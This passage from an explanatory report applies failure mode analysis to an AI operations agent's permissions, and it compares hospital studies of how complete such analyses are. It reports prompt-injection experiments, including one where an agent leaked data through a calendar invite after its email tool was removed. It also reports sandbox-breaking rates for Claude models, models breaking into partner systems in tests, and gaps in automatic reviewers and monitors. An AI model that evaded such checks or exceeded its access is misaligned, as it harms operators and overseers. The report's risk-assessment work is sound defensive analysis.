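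The simulation uses a graph of 17 invented agents and 15 arrows. When the researchers forced the trade-execution agent to fail, the software blocked six others and left ten running. The six were the failed agent's descendants, as the proof requires, so the simulation confirms that the code follows the rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule is useful. The researchers also chose the weights and penalties and drew the graph themselves, so they knew every arrow.

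Three of the six blocked agents monitor position limits, calculate exposure to other firms, and send alerts when a limit is breached. A bank probably needs those alerts more than usual when its trading agent has just failed, and the alerting agent was also still getting data from a healthy agent. Blocking an agent has consequences of its own, so it might be better to keep some downstream agents running, with a warning that part of their data is unreliable.

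### Older kinds of dependency map

Military planners have used dependency graphs to trace the consequences of a failure. *Mission Dependency Modeling for Cyber Situational Awareness* (Heinbockel, Noel and Curbo, 2016) describes a graph with layers for mission objectives, tasks, information and computer systems. A planner can start from a failed server and see which objectives it threatens. The *iMIA* framework adds probabilities to this kind of analysis for AI-driven missions where data are scarce.

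A related practice, crown jewels analysis, starts from the assets an organisation can't do without and works back to whatever could damage them. A small firm can list the five assets it would not survive losing, trace what could damage each one, and check whether that includes any of the agent's credentials. This takes much less work than mapping every system.

Turning such a map into a single number brings back the problems of scoring. *The Mission Dependency Index: Fallacies and Misuses* (Kujawski and Miller, 2009) criticised an index used to rank US infrastructure.

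Security specialists use attack graphs to show how an intruder could combine several weaknesses. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (2004), each box is one action by the intruder, and a path from top to bottom is a complete attack. The same kind of graph could show how an agent might cause harm by combining several harmless-looking permissions.

*An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compared an attack graph with real intrusions, apparently for the first time. Sommestad and Sandström set up 199 virtual machines in eight fictitious organisations and scanned them automatically for weaknesses. A tool called MulVAL then predicted which machines an intruder could fully control. Two Swedish teams, one of defence researchers and one of military security specialists, spent 48 hours trying to break in.

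| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Fully compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 (29%) |

The intruders had more success against the machines labelled "impossible" to compromise than against those labelled "possible." The 34 "impossible" machines they compromised are clearly errors. The 74 "possible" machines they failed to compromise aren't necessarily errors, since two days may not have been long enough.

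The search through the graph worked correctly, but its inputs were wrong. The scanner had missed the weaknesses that the intruders used on all 34 machines. Adding those weaknesses by hand corrected only seven of the predictions, because MulVAL also treated remote break-ins as giving only an ordinary user's privileges, when these break-ins gave full control. After the researchers corrected both inputs, MulVAL predicted all 40 successful attacks. An operator who overlooks a credential, or underestimates what it allows, could similarly conclude from a graph that an agent can't reach the production database when it can.

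### Missing arrows at large companies

Missing arrows are the main weakness of dependency graphs, even at companies with far more resources than a small software firm. *Hunting for Risky Dependencies* (Klein and Klein, 2024) describes an outage at Google Maps that began in a system for moderating changes to business listings. Engineers believed that a queue separated this system from the public, so a fault there would affect only internal users. But the queue used the same database as the moderation system. Like the backup on the production volume, it shared a component with what it was supposed to protect against. When the database slowed down, 12% of merchants couldn't create a listing and 1% couldn't edit one.

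Google found that its payment service relied on an internal Maps database to show customers their past purchases. The database's owners didn't know this. About 30 services in Search, Ads and Commerce turned out to rely on Maps systems that were meant only for internal use.

Microsoft's records were also incomplete. In *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems*, Ghosh, Grover and colleagues (2024) built a graph of 610 services to help engineers recognise related incidents. The company's dependency-tracking tool supplied only part of the graph, so they added an arrow wherever engineers had linked an incident in one service to an incident in another. The finished graph had more than 5,500 arrows, and the added ones greatly improved the results, although an arrow taken from an incident report can't help prevent that incident.

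The Google outage shows that outages can spread through a dependency that was missing from the map. Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, studied the causes, duration, impact and repair of 597 outages at 32 internet services, but nobody seems to have published a count of how often outages spread this way, which would be useful to know.

A missing arrow also undermines every calculation that uses the graph. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their blast-radius estimate assumes a complete graph. *Recursive Governance* takes its arrows from the dependencies declared in agents' configuration files, so if two agents share a database that neither file lists, the software won't block one agent when the other fails. Even a complete graph traces only how damage spreads from a failure, so it can miss hazards that arise when every part works as designed.

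### Finding the missing arrows

There are four main ways to look for missing arrows, and they find different things.

Access logs and network traffic show which systems actually communicate. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) describes software that identified all 20 services in a test system, and all 32 connections between them, from three minutes of traffic. The researchers built the test system themselves and used every connection at a steady rate, and they say they have no evidence about rarely used connections. Google traces requests by attaching a tag to each one that records where it started. Klein and Klein warn that the tag often gets lost when a request passes through a queue, which is worrying because the Maps outage also involved a queue.

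Code analysis can find connections that programs rarely use. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for dependencies that would let the failure of an unimportant service bring down an important one. The search found 4,155 of them among Uber's roughly 6,000 services. Monitoring live traffic revealed 3,041, and analysing the source code revealed the other 1,114, including some on paths used too rarely for the monitoring to catch.

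Fault injection means breaking something on purpose to see what else stops working. Uber gradually blocks all traffic to its less important services, and has run about 43 such drills on its live system. It also blocks those services for five minutes whenever it tests a new version of an important one. These tests caught three new unsafe dependencies in 45 days, during which Uber made about 8,000 deployments a week. Even after this work, Bansal and colleagues describe the company's internal dependency graph as "complex and not always well understood".

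Fault injection has limits for an agent's most dangerous actions, since a firm can't delete the only copy of a database to see what happens. It can instead cut off access to the database for a few minutes to find out what relies on it. It can also try restoring the backup to a new machine with the production volume disconnected. If the backup is on that volume, the restore will fail, but the firm won't lose any data.

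Credential scans are the most important check for agents. The analyst lists every credential the agent can read, including any that people have left in files, and checks with the service what each one permits. This reveals arrows that are missing from the logs because nobody has ever used them. An ordinary program makes much the same calls every day, so its logs eventually show most of what it depends on. But an agent can make a call that no program at the firm has ever made, so it may be able to delete the production volume even if a year of logs shows no such call.

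A search can always miss something, so the firm should assume that an agent can reach a resource unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. A good reason would be that the storage service rejects the agent's credential for anything in production, and that the firm has checked this by trying to delete an empty production volume.

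## Can the three scores be estimated for an AI agent?

A dependency graph helps the firm score severity because it shows what a wrong deletion would damage. It doesn't show how often the agent will delete the wrong volume, or whether anyone will stop it in time. So far, the operations agent's scores have been guesses. Researchers and AI developers have measured something close to each of the three scores on working agents, but the evidence is much better for severity than for the other two.

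### Severity depends mostly on the action

The severity scale in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* depends on whether anyone can undo an action, whether it reaches beyond the user's own files, and whether it gives somebody new access.

| Level | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing harmful |
| L1 | Tried something harmful, but a safeguard blocked it |
| L2 | A reversible action that affected only the user |
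| L3 | An irreversible action that affected only the user |
| L4 | An action that reached another person, an outside address or shared data |
| L5 | An action that gave somebody extra access |
| L6 | A chain of harmful actions of increasing severity |

In the experiment, a simulated office assistant with email, calendar and file tools read material that contained an attacker's hidden instructions. The experiment produced 410 scored episodes using four models. A program graded each episode by looking up the effects of the tools and checking whether the calls served the attacker's goal. Three language models from different companies then graded 188 of the episodes: all 94 in which the agent did something harmful, plus 94 harmless ones. They worked from a plain description of the tool calls and did not see the program's grades.

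The three judges agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91. This statistic compares the judges' disagreement with what chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The version for ordered scales counts a gap of several levels as worse than a gap of one. Each judge gave the same grade as the program in 86% to 97% of episodes.

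The test was easier than a seven-level scale suggests, because 79 of the 94 harmful episodes were L4. The judges mostly had to distinguish emails to the attacker from ordinary office work. Only one episode reached L5 and three reached L6, and all three judges graded every L6 chain as L4. They identified that the agent had sent data to the attacker but not that deleting the evidence made the episode more severe. Three episodes is a small sample, but the judges all made the same mistake, and it would also be easy to make on a worksheet with one row per action.

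Grading by effect can catch attacks that a check for one expected kind of attack misses. When a filter removed the email tool, the benchmark's own measure of successful attacks fell from 40% to zero. But in one episode the agent still got the message out by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The program graded this L4 because the message had reached an outsider, regardless of which tool the agent used.

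The scale ranks kinds of harm but not amounts. Deleting the production database would be L4 because other people rely on it, but one malicious calendar invitation would also be L4. Anthropic graded its coding agent's sessions on a scale that does account for amount, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On that scale, 0 is a fully reversible change, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A model assigned the grades, and Anthropic gives no measure of how consistent they were.

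Severity also depends on the environment. Adding text to a file counted as irreversible in the office simulation because its drive kept no old versions, but the same action would be reversible on a drive that keeps them. So the firm has to rescore severity when it changes its backups or storage settings. It has to rescore after changing the model only if the new model comes with new tools or credentials.

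### Knowing that an action is dangerous

It would save time to have the agent's own model fill in the severity column, and the answers might well be good. They wouldn't show how the agent will behave. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this with 328 cases from a simulated environment. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. The researchers used each case in three ways:

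| Test | Share passed, by model |
|---|---|
| Is this action risky, described in general terms? | Over 98% |
| Is this action risky, given the full record of tool calls? | 60% to 88% |
| Does the agent act safely when placed in the same situation? | 5% to 26% |

The study's design exaggerates the gap. Every case was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have answered every question correctly. The researchers also chose cases in which agents had already acted dangerously, so the bottom row isn't an error rate for ordinary work. Most of the models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better. Still, a model that correctly describes a deletion as catastrophic may carry it out anyway, so its answer can't justify a low occurrence score.

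The gap can also be useful. Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the same model criticise each proposed action before it ran, based on a summary in general terms. For GPT-4o, this raised the share of safe behaviour from 9% to 72%, while a safety warning in the prompt raised it only to 54%. A second copy can therefore catch many unsafe actions even though, as Ghanem points out, it isn't an independent check.

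### Why occurrence isn't a fixed property of an agent

Unlike a transistor's failure rate, an agent's error rate can change whenever somebody updates the model, rewrites the prompt or assigns a different kind of task.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports a test of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's restricted-access model for work such as security research. Anthropic put the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. On the car industry's scale, where an occurrence score of 10 means at least 100 failures per thousand, only Mythos 5 would score 10. Neither figure should go in the operations agent's worksheet, because the agent doesn't normally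 work in a weakened sandbox. But a firm that applied the older model's rate to the newer one would have overestimated it by a factor of 12, and a later version could just as well be worse.

The software around the model matters too. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester hired by Anthropic, ran 72 attacks ten times each, with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access to the computer, and 5.8% of the time when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. The tester had developed the attacks against an older Claude model that wasn't part of the comparison. A real attacker could develop them against the model the firm uses, which would probably raise the success rate. By the time Anthropic published the results, three weeks after the date of the software versions tested, OpenAI had released a new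 version of its reviewer.

An agent can also behave differently when nothing has changed. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran the same models on the same tasks more than once, with all the tools working. Two runs ended in the same state only 63% of the time, and the figure for individual models ranged from 42% to 84%. Different end states aren't necessarily wrong, but one successful trial is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

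Failures also come in clusters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. All four happened in tests that the same partner had built, where a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so if 100 copies read the same web page and one follows instructions hidden in it, many of the others probably will too. The firm would then have to deal with dozens of failures at once, even if the average failure rate looked tolerable.

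The rate of these incidents depends heavily on which transcripts one counts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, which makes the rate four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. An analyst could defend either rate, but the two would lead to very different occurrence scores.

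### What a clean test record supports

A firm could try to settle the matter by testing the agent until it is satisfied. If the agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After 300 runs without a failure, the firm can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. An agent that fails once in 100 runs would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. The firm can't tell from these tests whether the agent fails once in 120 runs or once in a million. A single failure in the 300 would raise the 1% upper bound to about 1.6%.

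The earlier estimate for volume deletion was one mistake in 10,000. Supporting that figure would take 30,000 deletions without a mistake, or 125 years at 20 a month. The firm could test the agent on empty volumes instead, but a test account may not have the long, nearly identical names that cause mistakes in the live one.

If the firm cautiously used the upper bound from 300 tests without a failure, its expected monthly loss from volume deletion would rise from $2,000 to $200,000. The higher figure wouldn't mean the agent was worse, but the firm has no evidence for the lower one.

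Repeating an attack also provides less evidence than trying a different one. None of Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 when Anthropic's automatic reviewer was on. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3 ÷ 720, or about 0.4%. But there were only 72 different attacks, and if an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, the bound is closer to 3 ÷ 72, or about 4%.

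A month's records can be enough to estimate the rate of a frequent error. If the firm checks 2,000 wiki searches and finds 20 stale answers, the true rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.5%. That range is narrow enough to decide how much to spend on labelling old pages.

### Whether the agent notices that something is wrong

The detection score depends on who or what is checking for failures. The agent receives the result of every tool call first, and it could stop before its next action if the result looks wrong.

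To test how often agents notice faulty tool calls, Kraishan gave six models 24 multi-step tasks and made one tool call go wrong in most runs. Some faults were obvious, because the tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a parameter that had supposedly been renamed. In other runs the tool returned a plausible wrong answer, such as a number 20% to 60% away from the true value or a list with an item missing. The analysis covers 1,694 of the 1,920 trials, because it excludes runs in which the agent never triggered the planned fault.

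| What the tool returned | How often the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| A correct result | 26.8% |
| A plausible wrong result | 58.8% |
| An explicit error | 91.3% |

The 58.8% is generous, since agents also complained about more than a quarter of correct results. If they would have complained just as often by chance when the result was wrong, they really detected only about 44% of the wrong results. (This comes from dividing the extra 32 percentage points by the 73.2% of cases in which they wouldn't have complained anyway.)

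The firm's detection score of 8 for a stale wiki page looks about right, because a stale page is a plausible wrong result, which agents often miss. A single score for "the search tool fails" would not be right, because it would average that kind of failure with one that agents nearly always notice.

Kraishan added a line to the prompt telling two of the models to check every result, but their detection of wrong values barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. Models that reason at length before acting detected faults at a rate 9 percentage points lower than ordinary models from the same families, although they changed their next action more often. None of the six models is among today's strongest. The study also judged detection by what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it was counted as missing it.

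### What monitoring software catches

The firm could have separate software watch the agent. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* tested this with an agent that checks financial documents for auditors, using a testbed from Reins AI, a US company. The 220 runs used generated documents for 120 fictional companies and a second set for 100 of them, with one planted error in each, such as a wrong total or a date out of order.

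The agent had two known defects. It read every document as an invoice, and the component meant to compare documents received nothing to compare. The monitoring software produced the same pattern of findings whether or not a run contained a planted error.

The software then sorted its 10,453 findings by severity. It tracked 10,210 automatically and sent 243 to people, which cut the number they had to read by nearly 98%. But 220 of the 243 came from the simulator wrongly counting hidden system files as missing documents. The invoice defect produced 10,057 findings, and the software graded each as marginal and sent none to a person. The researchers could see the defect from the number of findings, but the sorting rule was applied to each finding separately, so it could not have flagged the defect.

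The researchers had planned to rank findings by severity, probability and exposure. They used severity alone because they could not estimate probability or exposure from a single test system.

Searching records afterwards can also miss incidents, which matters for the logged tier. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. The company did not find the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026, until August. A seven-month delay might only be embarrassing for a wrong refund, but it is far too long for a stolen credential.

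Recent models are also becoming harder to monitor, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's pre-release tests. Changing the model can therefore make a detection score wrong even if the monitoring stays the same.

### Human approval as a detector

The approval tier relies on a person to catch the mistake, and developers now have data on how often people do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%.

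Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. For a better test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was about to make automatic review the default, so it had a reason to publish results like these. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. An engineer faced with a request to delete her own company's database would probably check more carefully. Normal use shows some sign of this, since people reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual requests. Even so, 13.6% is far below the 80% assumed in the earlier calculations for the operations agent.

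The number of requests is probably a large part of the problem. Under the firm's RPN cut-offs, with the stricter detection scores, wiki searches, record lookups, emails and volume deletions all need approval. Using the monthly figures from the expected-loss table:

- Requests: 2,000 + 1,000 + 600 + 20 = 3,620 a month, or about 172 each working day
- Time at one minute each: about 60 hours a month
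- Requests containing a mistake: about 28 a month, or one in 129
- Wrong volume deletions: one in about 1.8 million requests

Someone who approved every request without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time. By the fifty-first request, less than a third of the way through the day, the firm's reviewer would be in the range where the paid testers caught only 5%. If the firm required approval only for deleting volumes and production credentials, the reviewer would get 30 requests a month, or one or two a day.

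Even a poor reviewer can be worth the cost when there are so few requests to review. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistaken volume deletions saves an average of $272 a month for about $83 of staff time, but the chance of losing a volume within ten years falls only from 21% to 19%. At a catch rate of 5%, the average saving is $100 a month, only slightly more than the staff time costs.

People also bypass the requests. By June 2026, about half of the coding agent's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules in effect allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. An action assigned to the approval tier can therefore run without anyone approving it.

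### Replacing the reviewer with a model

Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that checks each risky tool call before it runs, blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only six that the reviewer had allowed, so using both would have caught 943, or 89.6%.

The reviewer's catch rate varies with the kind of failure. The tests below used different versions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable:

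| Dangerous actions tested | Share the automatic reviewer stopped |
|---|---|
| 1,053 planted commands | 89% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 83% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | 94% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic improved the reviewer | 93% |

The real actions are the most relevant to a firm with an overeager agent, but there were only 52 of them, so the true share missed could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history.

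None of these figures should go straight into the detection column for volume deletion. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not what the tools returned. Anthropic hides the results so that instructions planted in them can't influence the reviewer. As a result, the reviewer can't distinguish a job name the agent found in a search from one it made up, and the same would be true of storage volume names. The fixed rule against deleting attached volumes would be more reliable for this mistake. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

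### How often to redo each score

The three scores go out of date for different reasons, so one annual review of the worksheet won't do.

| Score | Best available evidence | When to redo it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The action's effects, traced on the dependency graph | When data, backups, tools or credentials change |
| Occurrence of frequent errors | Logs and checked samples | When the model, prompt, tools or type of task changes |
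| Occurrence of rare, severe errors | An upper bound from tests | The same, and when new kinds of attack appear |
| Detection by software | Planted faults of the same kind | When the model or the monitoring changes |
| Detection by people | Planted requests | When the number of requests or the reviewer changes, and regularly in between |

Model changes alone can make this a lot of work. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out*). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) on 9 November. A firm that always used the newest version would have had to measure occurrence again about every 11 weeks. It could keep an older version for longer, but would miss improvements like the one in the sandbox test.

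New information can change a score even if the agent stays the same. In its September *System Card*, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because the incidents in its security tests had made it less certain.

The firm can measure its own reviewers, as Anthropic's study did, by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request that does nothing if somebody approves it. Two fake requests a month would give 24 results after a year. If the reviewer caught 20 of them, the true catch rate could be anything from about 63% to 95%. That range is wide, but it is a better basis for the detection score than an assumed 80%.

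## Do failure mode analyses anticipate the incidents that follow?

A firm can plant a fake request only for a mistake it has already thought of. A failure mode that nobody lists gets no scores and doesn't affect the agent's permissions. Researchers in hospitals have tested how complete such lists are. They take a finished analysis, collect incident reports for the same process, and count how many incidents match a listed failure mode. For those that match, they can also compare the team's scores with how often the failure happened and how much harm it did.

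In some of these studies, the incidents happened before the analysis. Team members may remember those incidents, which should make the test easier than real prediction, but the teams still missed many of them.

### How many incidents were on the list?

In 2009, Shebl and colleagues recruited teams at two English teaching hospitals to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The incident database for the previous three years held 22 relevant reports, and the teams had listed the types of incident in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common incident in the database. The remaining two were prescriptions that gave the wrong route for the drug.

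The other evidence comes from radiotherapy. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*, compared 63 failure modes in treatment planning with 33 near misses from their department's records. The analysis had failed to anticipate 13 of the near misses. At Johns Hopkins, a 14-person committee listed 127 failure modes in one analysis and 159 in another. According to AuntMinnie's *Improving radiation oncology safety is a continuous process* (2011), a trade-press account of the study, 42% of the errors that staff reported over three months were not among the listed failure modes. Gilmore and Rowbottom compared their lung radiotherapy analysis with two years of incidents, and it had missed 13 of the 38.

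*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing prediction, because the German hospital in the study listed its failure modes before collecting 15 months of incident reports. The list covered five of the six adverse events (incidents that affected care) but only 17 of the 31 relevant near misses.

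| Study | Process | Incidents not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | Two antibiotics | 9 of 22 (41%) |
| Johns Hopkins, reported by AuntMinnie | Radiotherapy | 42% |
| Yang and colleagues | Radiotherapy planning | 13 of 33 (39%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | Lung radiotherapy | 13 of 38 (34%) |
| Kornek and colleagues | Radiotherapy, adverse events and near misses | 15 of 37 (41%) |

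Yang and colleagues give their own result as 17%, which sounds much better than 39%. They added the 13 missed events to the 63 listed failure modes, making 76 known ways for the process to fail, and 13 is 17% of 76. This measures how much the incident reports added to the department's list. It doesn't measure how often the list covered what happened. If the team had added 100 more failure modes that never occurred, the figure would have fallen to 13 out of 176, or 7%, without the team anticipating a single extra near miss. A firm that wants to know how often its next incident will be something it never listed needs the 39%. (Kornek and colleagues cite the result the wrong way round, as 13 near misses identified.)

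The 76 failure modes are also a reason to do the analysis, because incident reports alone would have missed 43 of them, including some that could be severe. Goodrum and Varkey (2017), in *Prevention is better*, argue that hospitals rely too much on studying incidents afterwards and use failure mode analysis too little. This is a fair point about disasters, since it is better to identify them before they happen. But nobody knows how many of the 43 failures would ever have happened.

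### How far can the counts be trusted?

The five results are surprisingly close, but they all depend on voluntary reports, and staff report only a fraction of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a reporting system picked up only about 6% of the adverse events that researchers found by reviewing patients' records. The reports also come mostly from a few professions. *Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine* (Kapur, Goode and colleagues, 2013) found that therapists in a New York radiotherapy department filed 62.9% of the reports and radiation oncologists 0.4%. Incident reports may therefore contain little about mistakes in the doctors' own decisions.

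The samples are small too. With 13 misses out of 33, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 56%.

Deciding what counts as a match also takes judgement. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, had two researchers compare two lists of risks from the same clinics. The researchers agreed only moderately at first, with a kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.48. Vague entries match more incidents, so a firm could match every incident with a single entry such as "the agent does something wrong", which would be useless for setting permissions.

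Incident records may also undercount the failures an analysis correctly predicted. If a team lists a failure and fixes its cause, the incident never happens and so can't be counted as a correct prediction. This could make Kornek's list look worse than it was. Prevention can't explain the omitted doses in Shebl's study, because they happened before the analysis.

A bigger gap is that none of these studies compared the method with asking experienced staff what worried them. The closest comparison is from Potts and colleagues, who studied clinics for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. One group spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72 risks, while another spent two hours answering "what if" questions and listed 61. The FMEA group also considered causes and what to do about them, and it rated more of its risks as serious. But if the aim is just to list many things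 that could go wrong, FMEA may not be the fastest way.

### What did the teams leave out?

Of the 13 incidents that Gilmore and Rowbottom's team missed, six were delays, three were problems with appointment times, and one was a rare software fault. In two others, staff hadn't taken a weekly image, and in the last, nobody had told a patient that the purpose of the treatment had changed. The team had mostly discussed wrong actions rather than omitted or late ones. Gilmore and Rowbottom suspect that the scoring contributed, because severity scales describe measurable physical harm, which delays rarely cause.

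Shebl's teams likewise overlooked omitted doses. The US Department of Defense's 1980 checklist would probably have helped in both cases, because it makes analysts ask whether each output could fail to happen when needed.

Permissions can't do much about an agent's omissions. If the operations agent forgets to renew a security certificate, it makes no tool call for anyone to approve or refuse. Restricting an action can also cause harmful delays, for example if the agent needs approval to restart a failed service and nobody answers for an hour. The firm should therefore list "happens too late" as a failure mode for every action it plans to restrict.

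Teams also miss what lies outside the diagram they start from. Earlier investigations at the warfarin clinics had identified communication with patients' family doctors as a serious problem, but it was largely absent from both of Potts's lists. The groups had worked from a diagram that covered only the steps the clinics controlled. The FMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise, and it never reached the final list.

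Potts and colleagues estimated how many risks both groups had missed, using a method that biologists use to count animals. If one group finds about a third of the risks on the other's list, it has probably found about a third of all the risks there are:

Total risks ≈ 61 × 72 ÷ 23 ≈ 190

The 23 is the overlap between the lists, with each partial match counted as half. Together, the groups found about 110 different risks, so an estimated total of 190 would leave about 80 missing from both lists. The formula assumes that every risk is equally easy to find, but both groups probably found the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

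An analysis can miss serious failure modes as well as minor ones. Yang and colleagues found that the 13 missed events ranked in the lower half by RPN and were less severe on average than the listed ones. But an earlier abstract of the study, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), placed them in the "middle half" and mentioned that three of them had been rated severe or critical in the incident system. A firm most needs to know about serious events like these, even if the missed events are less severe on average.

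Kornek and colleagues found that the 16 failure modes they added because of incident reports had much the same RPNs as the original 23. In one of the added failure modes, which scored 320, a member of staff mistypes a patient's details, can't find the existing record and creates a second one, so a doctor may plan treatment without knowing about earlier radiation. Staff reported this seven times, and the department had no standard check that would catch it. Kornek and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Yang's because they didn't turn reports with trivial effects into new failure modes.

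### Did the scores match what happened?

Shebl's teams gave most failures a severity between 5 and 7, while the staff who reported similar incidents described no harm or minor harm. Both can be right, because the teams scored potential harm and the staff described actual harm. The difference in frequency is harder to explain. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, but the staff expected most of the similar incidents to recur about once a year. Under-reporting could account for some of this gap. Neither severity nor frequency scores correlated significantly with the reports, although 13 incidents are too few to rule out a relationship.

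In Gilmore and Rowbottom's study, five failure modes accounted for 18 of the 25 incidents that were on the list. Their RPNs ranged from 54 to 96, while the top four failure modes on the list scored between 252 and 400. The top three all had a detection score of 10, which means that staff would almost never notice them and so could rarely report them. The incident counts therefore don't show that the RPN ranked the wrong failures highest. For the same reason, the operations firm shouldn't lower its scores for stale wiki pages just because nobody complains about them.

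Koo, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Radiotherapy Risk Estimation Based on Expert Group Survey*, tested how experts score failures separately from whether they list them. They sorted 1,163 incidents from a mainly European database into 144 types and asked 19 Korean medical physicists to score each type. They then multiplied the occurrence score by the detection score and compared the result with the number of incidents of each type. None of the ten highest-scoring types was among the ten with the most incidents.

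Koo and colleagues still call FMEA "a good predictor". They found that the experts' grades differed from those based on the database by an average of only 0.8 points on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in such an average, so even grades picked at random could have had an average difference of zero.

Differences between Korean and European hospitals may explain part of the mismatch, as may the survey's inclusion of only physicists. But the experts may also have judged how likely a step was to fail each time and forgotten how often staff perform it. Seven of the ten most common incident types occurred during treatment, while five of the experts' top ten came from simulation (the scan and set-up before treatment starts). A patient has 20 to 30 treatment sessions, so treatment offers many more chances for error than simulation. An agent's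 operator could make the same mistake. The operations firm can avoid it by using expected loss, which counts the calls separately from the error rate.

### Do different people give the same scores?

The members of Gilmore and Rowbottom's team each scored 34 failure modes before meeting. Their scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than 5 points for 17 of the failure modes, and by at least 7 points for 10 of them. Often, one person had pictured a rare and severe version of the failure and another a common and mild one. The team agreed on the scores in a two-hour meeting.

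Differences this large could change an agent's permissions. Volume deletion has an occurrence score of 2 and an RPN of 180, so it needs approval. If a colleague scored occurrence at 8, the RPN would be 720 and the firm would withhold the credential. Ranking by severity wouldn't solve the problem, because one scorer might have an empty disk in mind and another the customer database. The scorers need to agree on exactly what goes wrong before they choose numbers.

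Even when one team agrees on its analysis, another team may reach a different one. Potts and colleagues describe an earlier study by Shebl's group in which two teams analysed the same process. The teams drew similar maps of it but identified only a few of the same failures, and they scored the severity of those differently. Shebl and colleagues later concluded that bringing a team together to discuss failures is useful, but turning the failures into numbers is unnecessary. They worried that teams would try to lower the RPN instead of protecting patients. A firm setting permissions still has to rank actions to some extent, but it can record disagreements and use the stricter tier until the scorers resolve them.

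### A listed hazard with the wrong severity

Even a complete list doesn't help if the analysts underestimate one of the failures on it. MCAS is software on the Boeing 737 MAX that automatically pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates that the aircraft is meeting the air at too steep an angle. False sensor readings triggered it on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

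Boeing had considered the hazard of unintended MCAS activation, including the largest movement the software could command, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. Boeing classified it as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

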